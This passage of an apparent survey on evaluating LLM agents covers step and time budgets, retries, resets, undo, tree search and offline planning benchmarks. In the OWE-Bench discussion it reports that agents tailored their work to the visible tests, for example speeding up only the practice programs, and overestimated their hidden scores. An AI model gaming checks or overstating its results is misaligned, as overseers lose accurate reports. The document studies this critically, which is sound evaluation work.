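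The paper also offers a proof that PASS@(k,T) can never fall as $T$ grows, since an agent can leave the extra steps unused, but its own results contradict this. On the comparison questions, the original model's pass@1 was 31.6% with two searches and 18.6% with five. Each figure comes from 6,400 attempts, so the drop is too large to be noise. The proof assumes that an attempt that succeeded under a short limit would have gone the same way under a longer one, which is false when an agent keeps searching after it could already answer.

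### Better recovery without better steps

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, use PASS@(k,T) to investigate where training gains come from. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on several kinds of task. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees the unit test results and can revise it, with up to ten submissions in total. InterCode-SQL works similarly with database queries. BFCL tests software tool use over up to 24 steps, and FrozenLake is a grid puzzle with up to 70 moves.

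The researchers fixed $k$ at 8 and varied the step limit. These are the results for the larger model, trained with rewards only for the final outcome.

| Task | Original, quarter of the limit | Trained, quarter of the limit | Original, full limit | Trained, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |
| BFCL | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
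| FrozenLake | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |

Training improved results on every task at the full step limit but worsened them on every task at a quarter of that limit. A tight limit makes some tasks impossible, such as a FrozenLake map whose shortest path is longer than the limit. This can't explain the worse results on the two programming tasks, where every submission is a complete answer, so one step is enough in principle. With two other training methods, the larger model kept a lead on FrozenLake and BFCL at a quarter of the limit but still fell behind on both programming tasks.

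To see why, Zhu and colleagues put the smaller model, before and after training, into identical situations taken from the middle of earlier runs and sampled 16 next actions from each version. They calculated exactly how good each FrozenLake move was, and scored each DeepCoder-MT program by the share of unit tests it passed. The trained version chose better than the original in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT ones. When the researchers first planted a mistake, it chose better in 65.7% and 67.3%, respectively. It also finished the task more often than the original after a planted mistake, by 51.3% to 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% to 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT.

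So a success rate can rise because an agent gets better at retrying, even though its ordinary steps are no better or slightly worse. The evidence comes from small models and artificial mistakes, either random bad moves or code that a weaker model had damaged. The score for programs also ignores what the agent might learn from submitting a rough draft. But an error log from BFCL, which covers real failed tool calls, also supports this conclusion. The trained model corrected the failed call in its next step 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

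A plausible explanation is that agents are usually trained under a fixed and generous limit, where a success on the tenth submission earns the same reward as a success on the first. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit during training instead, the larger model's score on DeepCoder-MT at a quarter of the limit rose from 31.5% to 45.5%, above the original model's 42.8%. Its score at the full limit stayed about the same. Reliance on recovery therefore seems to come partly from the training conditions. Zhu and colleagues consider this reliance a risk in financial and database work, where an agent may not get a chance to recover.

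### What a larger budget buys

If success rises with $T$, the extra steps helped, but the rise alone doesn't show how. The agent may have used them to gather information before committing itself, or to correct mistakes.

Suppose a test has 20 corridors, each with 20 doors and a sign that identifies the right one. The sign is at the entrance in the first corridor, one step away in the second, and so on up to 19 steps. One agent always walks to the sign, reads it and opens the right door. Another ignores the sign and opens a new door at every step. With a limit of $T$ steps, the first agent escapes $T$ of the 20 corridors, and the second escapes $T$ on average. Their average success rates are therefore the same at every limit, from 25% with five steps to 100% with twenty, although the first agent never opens a wrong door.

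In many real tasks, the two uses of a step are hard to separate. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write tasks for another model, and one requirement is that the tasks have the right difficulty. Kimi K3's average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when the time limit increased from 45 to 180 minutes. The paper attributes the gain to difficulty, which the agent can get right only by running the other model on a draft and adjusting it. Each run both gives the agent information and exposes an error in the draft. The two conditions also differed in other ways, so the time limit may not account for the whole gain.

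More steps also give an agent more chances to tailor its work to the tests it can see. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents can check their work on provided cases as often as time allows, but hidden cases decide the score. On the 21 tasks where the two can be compared, scores were on average 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. The gap was still 12 points after excluding two tasks whose practice data deliberately came from a different setting. In one out of seven software attempts, the work passed every check on the provided cases and scored zero on the hidden ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, was supposed to make a programming language's interpreter faster, but sped up only the practice programs.

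In this design, the agent may retry freely before its work is scored on the hidden cases, but it gets no feedback from those cases and can't revise its work afterward. When Cole and colleagues asked the agents to forecast their hidden scores, the agents overestimated by 21 points on average.

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Because one attempt can contain many retries, an agent's design may get credit for gains that come from trying again. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested this on HumanEval, the set of 164 short programming problems introduced with Codex. They reran three published agent designs that debug their code, reflect on failures or search through alternative solutions. They compared these with a "retry" baseline that calls the model again, up to five times, if its program fails the example tests in the problem description. A "warming"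 baseline does the same but gradually raises the temperature, so later programs vary more.

| Agent, using GPT-4 | Solved | Cost of one pass over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion (reflects on failures) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (debugs step by step) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (searches through alternatives) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

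The figures are averages over five runs. Warming did about as well as the best elaborate design for less than half the cost, and LATS cost 55 times as much as warming while solving fewer problems. All six rows count as one attempt per problem, since only the final program is run on the hidden tests. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether debugging and reflection are useful, and say they might help on harder tasks. On HumanEval, a single model call already scored within about ten points of the maximum, leaving little room for improvement.

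They concluded that new agent designs should be compared with a retry baseline and that reports should include cost. Later, in the resampling work described in the previous section, Stroebl and colleagues found that faulty tests limit what simple retries can achieve. Cole and colleagues found a similar limit in engineering, where picking the best of eight attempts by its score on the provided cases captured about half of the gain available from picking by hidden score.

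*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports a case in which the more elaborate method scored higher in the same amount of time. In a dungeon game, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a best score of 17.1 when it spent 12 hours revising its solution in response to feedback, and 22.4 when it divided the 12 hours between playing and improving its own harness. GPT-5.4's best scores were 9.9 and 13.3, respectively. The paper plots the best score reached so far, so its curves can't fall however many bad tries an agent makes.

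### One long run or several short ones

A tester with eight hours of computing time can give an agent one long attempt or several short ones. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of research engineering, was an early test of this choice. According to Cole and colleagues' summary, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts. Agents that do best with short attempts presumably gain more from starting over than from building on their earlier work.

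Cole and colleagues repeated the comparison as a randomized test on five of their tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had either one run with the full time limit or two runs with half the limit each. For the paired short runs, the researchers kept the one that scored better on the provided cases. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). It would still have been 3.4 points ahead if the researchers had chosen the better short run with hindsight. The long run's advantage was largest in model training, at 13 points, and two of the five tasks were ties.

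Other recent results favour shorter runs. *Infrathon* (2026) tests agents on speeding up AI infrastructure. On its operator tasks, which involve individual computing routines, the best of four short runs reached 102.6% of the performance of one long run with the same total computing time. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 on 29 machine-learning tasks. Single runs improved as their time limit rose, but when several runs shared a total of six hours and only the best was kept, raising the limit beyond about three hours per run added little.

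Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. An agent writing a short routine has less to build on, so it may lose little by starting again, while an agent that trains a model or designs an aircraft loses hours of work. The method of choosing the winning run can't fully explain the disagreement, because the short runs in *OWE-Bench* did worse even when the best one was always chosen.

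Extra time doesn't help every agent equally, either. In *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full limit. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. A leaderboard at a single limit would have shown only one of these results.

### The limit as an instruction

Zhu and colleagues' agents could see in their prompt how many steps they had left, so a lower limit may have changed their choices as well as cutting runs short. Cole and colleagues isolated this effect by telling Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours and changing nothing else. When told it had eight hours, the model scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Yet no run reached its limit, and about four in five of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Under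 the shorter limit, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour.

Agents respond differently to time limits. The two GPT models used nearly all of every limit, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 82 to 88% and Opus 60 to 75%. GLM-5.3 worked equally long on the aircraft and scored the same whether the stated limit was eight hours or sixteen. Testers therefore can't infer an agent's performance under a short limit by cutting off the transcripts of long runs, since an agent that expects a short run may work differently from the start.

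### What a report has to disclose

To interpret a pass@1, a reader needs the following details about the budget.

- The limit on steps, tokens, time or money, and what counts as one step. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested nine agents on open research problems, the agent with the longest median run, at 19.5 hours, recorded the fewest steps, partly because each harness counts steps differently.
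- What the clock covers and what happens when it runs out. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data-science benchmark with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, times the agent's work but not the scoring afterwards. It marks a run that exceeds the limit as a timeout, even if the agent has left a finished file.
- Whether the agent knew the limit, and how much of it the agent used.
- What feedback the agent received during the run, and how closely its tests resembled the scorer's.
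- How many answers the agent could submit, and whether the first, the last or the best one counted.

It also helps to report scores at several limits, including the shortest one at which the task can be completed. If an agent submits complete answers, testers can score its first submission with little extra work. However, that score may understate how well the agent can do with one submission, because an agent that expects feedback has good reason to submit a rough draft first. To measure this fairly, testers have to allow only one submission and tell the agent so before it starts.

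## Resets, undo and saved states in test environments

Extra steps help an agent only if it can still reach the goal after its earlier mistakes. In most tests it can, because the tester can reset the environment or has given the agent a way to undo its mistakes. Outside tests, there is often no way to do either.

### What a reset restores

For a programming task, the tester usually puts the agent in a container, an isolated set of files and programs built from a stored image. After the attempt, the tester deletes the container and builds a new one from the same image, which restores any file the agent deleted. Web tests typically use a private copy of a shop or forum, and a reset replaces its database with the original. A game restarts from the opening position.

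A version control program such as Git keeps earlier versions of files, and the agent itself can recover one with a command. Programmers have this option in their ordinary work, so an agent that relies on it in a test can do the same on the job. If an agent books the wrong flight, however, the airline will not restore its database to an earlier state.

Resets also restore only what is in the tester's copy. Rebuilding a container doesn't recall an email the agent sent from it, and Git can't recover a file that nobody saved to it.

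### Fresh starts, undo and saved states

In a reset, the tester returns the environment to its starting state between attempts. Undo is an action the agent takes during an attempt, such as cancelling a booking or pressing a Back button. It uses a step and works only where the environment offers such an action. A saved state is a copy of the whole environment stored partway through an attempt. Restoring it reverses everything that has happened since, including actions that have no undo.

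*Clearing the Fog* (2026) describes two ways an agent can go back within an attempt. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent clicks the site's Back button. In the database tasks of InterCode-SQL, the agent names an earlier point in its history and the harness returns it there. This jump changes what the model reads but doesn't by itself undo changes to the database, so it is equivalent to restoring a saved state only if the agent hasn't changed any data.

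In *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), the agent decides when to return to a saved state. In one example, it played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent got one of two boxes into place in four turns, then spent six turns walking around without moving either box. It asked for a rewind to the end of turn four and solved the puzzle in two more turns. It could probably have walked back instead, since no box had moved in those six turns. If it had pushed a box into a corner, only a saved state or a fresh start would have helped, because the player can't pull boxes.

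### Tree search on websites

Search programs use saved states systematically. They try several actions from the same point, compare the results and continue from the best one. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, applied this to web agents running on GPT-4o. Their program keeps a list of pages it can explore and repeats four steps:

1. It takes the most promising page from the list.
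2. GPT-4o scores the page from screenshots: 1 if the task looks complete, 0.5 if the agent seems to be on track and 0 otherwise. The program averages 20 such judgements.
3. The agent proposes up to five next actions. The program carries out each of them on the site and adds the resulting pages to the list.
4. The program goes back to the most promising page that remains.

The search ends when a page scores above a threshold or the program has examined 20 pages. The agent then moves to the best page found.

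To go back to a chosen page, the program resets the whole site and replays the actions that led there. The browser's Back button isn't enough, because it can lose text that the agent has typed. The method assumes that a reset can undo any action and that the site will respond to the same actions in the same way. Both assumptions hold on a test site. On a real site, if one of the five candidate actions is to place an order, the program places the order before evaluating that action. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a classifier or fixed rules to prevent the search from taking such actions.

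The search raised the agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on copies of three websites, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the related WebArena. The agent could take only five actions in these runs, but the limit didn't count actions it tried and abandoned during the search.

Koh and colleagues also compared saved states with fresh starts on 200 of the tasks. Without search, the agent solved 24.5%. When it made several complete attempts and GPT-4o picked the best, the success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search reached 32% with five pages examined per search and 37% with twenty, so the agent gained more from returning to the middle of a task than from starting over. Replacing GPT-4o's judgement with the benchmark's own scorer raised the success rate to 43.5%, which shows that the results also depended on how well the program could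 recognise a good page.

LATS, the expensive search method from the previous section's comparison of programming agents, is a similar design. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted it from Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from programs that play Go. To decide where to continue, it computes for each state $s$

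$$V(s)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}},$$

where $V(s)$ is the state's estimated value, $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $N(p)$ is the same count for the state before it, and $w$ sets how strongly the search favours neglected options. From the chosen state, the agent tries several actions, scores the results and carries on until the attempt ends. The program then updates the values along the path. After a failure, the model also reflects on what went wrong, as in Reflexion.

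In WebShop, an attempt ends with a purchase, and the environment then reports how well the product matches the request. LATS could make up to 30 attempts per request. It succeeded on 38% of 50 requests, three more requests than the best of 30 separate attempts (32%). The same model without search succeeded on 28%.

Zhou and colleagues argue that undoing steps is no obstacle in many language tasks, because pasting in the earlier text returns the model to that point. This is true of a mathematics problem, where there is nothing outside the text to undo. But after a purchase in a real shop, the model would read a history in which it hasn't bought anything, while the order would still stand. In discussing limitations, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS needs an environment that can return to earlier states, but they see this as an opportunity because many environments can.

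Later systems still rely on returning to earlier states. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) treats computer use as a depth-first search, in which the agent follows one path until it runs out of options and then returns to the nearest point with an untried one. To make returning more reliable, *WebOperator* (2025) replays the necessary actions in a second browser tab, checks each page against a stored snapshot, and moves the main session only if everything matches. Both tabs use the same server, though, so the check protects the agent's place on the site but doesn't stop replayed actions from changing the site's records.

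### Searching over predicted outcomes

An agent can also plan by comparing actions without carrying them out, rather than retrying as tree search does. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, which works this way. The agent proposes several actions, and a language model describes how the page would change after each one. GPT-4o scores the descriptions on the same three-point scale that Koh and colleagues used, and the agent carries out only the action with the best score.

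Gu and colleagues compared the methods on 233 VisualWebArena tasks and on two benchmarks that use live websites. All the agents in the table ran on GPT-4o.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web (live) | Mind2Web-Live (live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | not feasible | not feasible |

WebDreamer achieved about 70% of tree search's gain on the test sites, and the remaining gap is only six tasks. It took 4 to 5 steps per task, while tree search took 10 to 14. The two methods could not be compared on live sites, which nobody can reset.

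Most of WebDreamer's improvement came from predicting what each action would do. When GPT-4o rated the candidate actions without first describing their outcomes, the agent improved only a little. WebDreamer did best when it looked one step ahead. Its advantage shrank at two and three steps because the model generated follow-up actions that weren't available on the predicted page. Since the agent acts on its predictions, a wrong prediction can still lead it to place the wrong order.

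These results are for a 2024 model, so they show what each method added then, not how well current agents perform. Unreliable predictions are still a problem, however. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, gave an agent running on the newer Gemma-4-26B no predictions, noisy ones or perfect ones. Perfect predictions improved its choice of actions, while noisy ones made it worse than having none. Their system, WorldEvolver, hides low-confidence predictions and learns from its wrong ones. It outperformed the other prediction methods they tested in two text-based environments, one with household tasks and one with science experiments. They didn't test it on websites, so its results can't be compared directly with WebDreamer's.

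### Reinforcement learning without free resets

Robotics researchers faced the problem of resets earlier, because resetting a physical robot's environment takes human work, such as picking up objects the robot has dropped. In standard reinforcement learning, the algorithm can return to a starting state at any time, and often does so thousands or millions of times. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines a setting in which the environment starts once and the agent continues from wherever it ends up. The setting allows for occasional help by including a probability $\epsilon$ that someone resets the environment at any given step, so the agent can expect a reset about every $1/\epsilon$ steps. Common benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. For a real robot, Sharma and colleagues consider a reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps reasonable, or once every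 few hours or days.

They measure performance in two ways. *Deployed* evaluation takes what the agent has learned and tests it from a normal starting state, as most benchmarks do. *Continuing* evaluation averages the reward $r$ over the agent's whole life, including its practice:

$$\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

An environment can be called reversible if it is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to any state it has left. A robot arm can practise opening and closing a door forever, but once it pushes an object out of reach, it cannot get the object back.

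Performance dropped as resets became rarer. With frequent resets, a simulated robot learned to insert a peg perfectly, while methods designed for rare resets scored at most 0.02 out of 1. But on a task that involved moving a mug around a table, agents trained with frequent resets lost 37% of their performance when the starting position varied, while agents trained by two methods that used few resets lost 2% and 14%. Agents that always start from the same tidy state may not learn to handle others.

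Other researchers have tried to estimate which actions are reversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that trains a model to predict whether a transition between two states is more likely than its reverse. The estimate should be near 50% if the agent moves between the states equally often in both directions, and near 100% if it never comes back. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging reversibility over a fixed time window and applying one threshold everywhere.

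Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, raise another objection to estimates based on the order of events. An object lying on the floor looks the same from one moment to the next, so that order can't show whether it is just resting there or is lost for good. The estimate could still flag the fall, because it happens in only one direction. *REVERSAL-BENCH* uses brute force to determine whether recovery is possible. It saves the simulator's state, tries to recover from it and then restores it.

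To isolate the effect of irreversibility, Shaik and Venkataraman built pairs of environments that differ only in whether the agent can recover. In one pair, a robot arm moves a cube on a table. As they moved the goal closer to the edge, the share of runs without resets that ended with the cube out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With a shelf below the edge to catch the cube, that share stayed at zero, although the cube left the table just as often.

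Predicting a fall didn't always help prevent it. In a variant where the cube started out sliding towards the edge, a learned monitor predicted the falls almost perfectly, but the arm couldn't reach around the cube to stop it.

### A model of errors and repairs

A simple model shows how much a success rate can depend on repairs. Suppose a task has $m$ steps. At each step the agent makes an error with probability $e$, and it repairs each error with probability $r$. A step causes lasting trouble only if the agent makes an error and fails to repair it, so the chance of completing the task is

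$$\bigl(1-e(1-r)\bigr)^m.$$

An agent that takes 50 steps, makes an error on 5% of them and repairs 90% of its errors has a $0.995^{50}$, or about 78%, chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors. If it couldn't repair any, the chance would be $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. The table shows how each allowance would affect this agent.

| Allowance | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no repairs | 8% |
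| Five attempts with fresh starts, no repairs | 33% |
| One attempt, undo repairs 90% of errors | 78% |
| One attempt, saved state allows one retry of each failed step | 88% |

The last two rows assume that the agent or the harness notices the error in time.

The score depends only on the product $e(1-r)$. An agent with a 0.5% error rate that could not repair any errors would also score 78%. If a new job made every error permanent, that agent would still score 78%, while the one that relies on repairs would drop to 8%.

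The model assumes that errors are independent and that $e$ and $r$ are the same at every step, which is rarely true. *PACE* (2026) contrasts a sliding-tile puzzle, where every move is reversible and a mistake only wastes moves, with Sokoban, where one push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Sokoban, $r$ is close to 1 for some moves and 0 for others. Errors also cause further errors. An agent that misreads a request at step 3 may take forty more steps based on that misreading, which can also keep it from noticing the mistake.

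The 8% may therefore be too pessimistic. If the agent never makes errors on half of the tasks and has a 10% error rate on the others, its average error rate is still 5%, but it succeeds about 50% of the time without repairs. An agent that knows it can't undo anything may also act more carefully, which would lower $e$. The model shows how sensitive a score can be to repairs, but a tester who wants the score without repairs has to disable them and run the test.

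### Damage that the success rate leaves out

In the example with undo, about 90% of the successful runs contain at least one repaired error, and the average successful run contains 2.3. If the agent could not repair errors but could restart without limit, it would eventually complete every task, after an average of 12 failed attempts. The tester could then report 100% success, and the resets would have erased the results of the failed attempts.

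When LATS is tested in WebShop, each attempt can end in a purchase, so the agent could buy 29 wrong products before the right one and still count as successful. In a real shop, the customer would receive all 30. Even when an attempt looks harmless, tree search can cause damage on branches that it later abandons, but Koh and colleagues don't count how often their agent took destructive actions.

Measures of irreversibility can also miss damage. Shaik and Venkataraman report that their agents with resets never ended an evaluation run with the cube out of reach. We can't infer from this how often those agents pushed the cube off the table while learning, since each reset put it back. The continuing evaluation of Sharma and colleagues has no separate practice period, so it would capture such failures if the reward penalized them.

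Testers could collect this information with little extra work. Just before each reset, they could compare the environment with its original copy and record every unwanted change, such as a deleted file or an extra order. They would also have to log actions the agent undid, because the final state no longer shows them and undoing an action may not reverse all its effects. For example, a real seller may ship an order before the agent cancels it.

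## Tests that judge a complete plan before it is carried out

A tester can rule out retries by asking the model for its whole plan in advance and checking the plan without carrying it out. Because the model issues no commands, it gets no error messages to learn from, and a bad plan does no damage. In the notation of Zhai and colleagues, this is one attempt with no steps in the environment ($k=1$, $T=0$). The check requires an exact description of how the world works, which nobody has for most office work or for the open web. Where one exists, a program can determine whether the plan would succeed and, if not, which step would fail.

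### Three blocks and a robot arm

Researchers usually write the description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation in automated planning. It lists each action's *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the action can be taken, and its *effects*, the facts that the action changes. Blocksworld, a widely used test domain, has four actions for a robot arm that can hold one block at a time.

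| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the arm is empty | The arm holds X |
| Put down X | The arm holds X | X is on the table, the arm is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The arm holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, the arm is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the arm is empty | The arm holds X, nothing is on Y |

Suppose C stands on A, B stands by itself on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

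1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No plan can be shorter, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. Now suppose a model tries to get A onto B straight away:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.
5. Pick up B.

This plan fails at step 5 because step 4 put A on B, and the arm can pick up B only if nothing is on it. The first four steps are all legal, but the mistake was at step 3, where the arm should have taken B. A plan can fail well after the step that caused the failure.

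Formally, let $s_0$ be the starting state, $G$ the set of states that satisfy the goal, and $\gamma(s,a)$ the state that results from action $a$ in state $s$, which is undefined if a precondition of $a$ doesn't hold in $s$. A plan $a_1,\dots,a_m$ is valid if

$$s_t=\gamma(s_{t-1},a_t)\ \text{is defined for every } t=1,\dots,m,\quad\text{and}\quad s_m\in G.$$

The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) follows this definition directly.

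A real arm that found B blocked at step 5 could take A off again and finish the tower in ten legal actions overall. An ordinary agent test would count that as a success, and a validator would also accept those ten actions if the model had written them all in advance. To penalise such detours, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues divide the length of the shortest valid plan by the length of the model's plan, which here gives 6/10, or 0.6. Detours were uncommon in their study, where 83% of the successful plans written in advance were as short as possible.

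### From PlanBench to Gemini 3.1 Pro

PlanBench, published in 2023 by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, applied this kind of checking to language models. According to a summary by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. In follow-up studies, asking a model to reason step by step helped in Blocksworld only with narrow, problem-specific prompts. Having models criticise their own plans made the plans worse, but feedback from a sound external checker improved them.

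In 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. It did much better than its predecessors but remained unreliable on larger or disguised problems. An early version, o1-preview, correctly identified only 27% of the unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

Those results no longer describe the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, but the new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls, but no tools. Any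 valid plan counted, however long.

The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string and ran the tasks again. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360, with a conventional planning program for comparison.

| Solver | Meaningful names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
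| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won one track of the 2023 competition. It ran on an ordinary processor, while the language models need clusters of graphics chips. It was allowed up to 30 minutes per task but usually needs only seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on one domain, Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches. Gemini solved 44 tasks there to Scorpion Maidu's 23, and without them it would trail by 201 to 211. Gemini solved the fewest tasks in Sokoban, where one bad push can make a task unsolvable. It solved 15 of 45 there, against Scorpion Maidu's 22.

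The rise from 0 to 245 is harder to explain away than the ranking. Several of the valid plans exceed 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps. In the previous section's model of errors and repairs, an agent that can't repair anything needs an error rate below about 0.35% per step to complete 200 steps half the time. However, long plans often repeat a simple pattern, and Corrêa and colleagues found that the models did especially well in repetitive domains, so length alone is a poor guide to how much foresight a plan took.

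### Remembered puzzles

Blocksworld and Sokoban have appeared in textbooks and research papers for decades, so a model may recognise them. Newly generated tasks prevent it from recalling a finished plan, but it can still recall a method. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it often solved Blocksworld by first moving every block to the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This method always works and requires little looking ahead.

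Random strings don't fully disguise a domain either. The model consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

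Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues invented two domains to address the same problem. In one, the model assigns internet traffic to servers with limited capacity, and in the other it moves hospital patients between beds that may be dirty or blocked. The new domains were not systematically harder than the three familiar ones.

Recall probably explains less of the results than critics feared, though neither experiment rules out that the models learned general procedures from training on many similar puzzles. That possibility matters a great deal to anyone trying to predict how a model will handle a job unlike any it has seen, but not to someone who just needs a delivery schedule, as long as the new job resembles the old ones.

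### Trial and error in the model's own text

A reasoning model may try a move in its working, reach a dead end and try another. It could be argued that such a model retries as much as any agent with a command line, but in working hidden from the scorer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more when the names were random strings, and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

Under the definitions used here, drafts that an agent rejects before acting count as planning. Planning programs likewise examine many possible states and return one sequence of actions. Drawing the line at action also has a practical basis, since a surgeon who considers three approaches and rejects two before operating still operates on the patient only once.

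Imagined attempts also require knowledge that real ones don't. The guesser in the corridor can find the exit by opening all 20 doors, but not by imagining opening them, because it doesn't know what is behind them. Likewise, a model that loses track of which block is on top can write ten drafts and find nothing wrong with any of them, because it needs a correct picture of the world to reject the bad ones.

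If something outside the model judges its drafts, each judged draft counts as a try, so a model whose tenth draft passes the test's validator has had ten tries. Kambhampati and colleagues have proposed a design of this kind, called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and a sound external checker vets them. If the same checker will be available on the job before a plan is carried out, the extra tries are harmless and the tester can reasonably allow them. Otherwise, only the first draft measures one-shot competence.

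A better reason for caution about these scores is that a PDDL task states every rule, so a careful model can simulate the consequences exactly. Most real work comes without such a list, so the model has to predict the consequences from general knowledge, as WebDreamer did with web pages. A high score is evidence that a model can plan when it knows the rules, but not that it knows the rules of a particular airline's booking system.

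### The same models planning offline and acting online

The October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also compares writing a whole plan with acting one step at a time. It uses 50 tasks in five domains, and ten of the tasks have no solution. The shortest valid plans for the other 40 range from 2 to 63 actions. The models receive the rules in plain English, while a hidden PDDL file defines which actions are legal.

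In the *offline* condition, the model returns a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable. In the *online* condition, an agent works through tools and can inspect the current state as often as its budget allows. Its first illegal action ends the attempt, but a misspelt command only produces an error message. The agent isn't told its budget, which is 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is greater, and 40 calls for unsolvable tasks.

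The researchers prove that the online condition can't be harder for an agent that uses it well. The agent can retrieve all the information in the offline description with four calls, write the whole plan privately, then carry it out action by action and submit. Every successful offline plan in the study would have fitted within the online budget.

The study used four older models without built-in reasoning to find out what prompting methods and agent designs add. Offline, each model used six prompting strategies, from a direct request to a search over partial plans. Online, each model ran in three agent designs. The first was ReAct, in which the model alternates between brief reasoning and a tool call. The second added a memory for lessons from malformed calls, and the third added a critic that reviews each action in advance. Each combination ran once on every task, for 1,800 attempts in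 total. The table shows success on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Model | Offline, direct request | Offline, best of six strategies | Online, best of three designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

Comparing the best of six strategies with the best of three favours the offline condition, because more strategies give more chances of a lucky result. The direct request is a fairer comparison, and the online agents do worse there too. The differences are only two to seven tasks per model, but they favour the offline condition for all four models.

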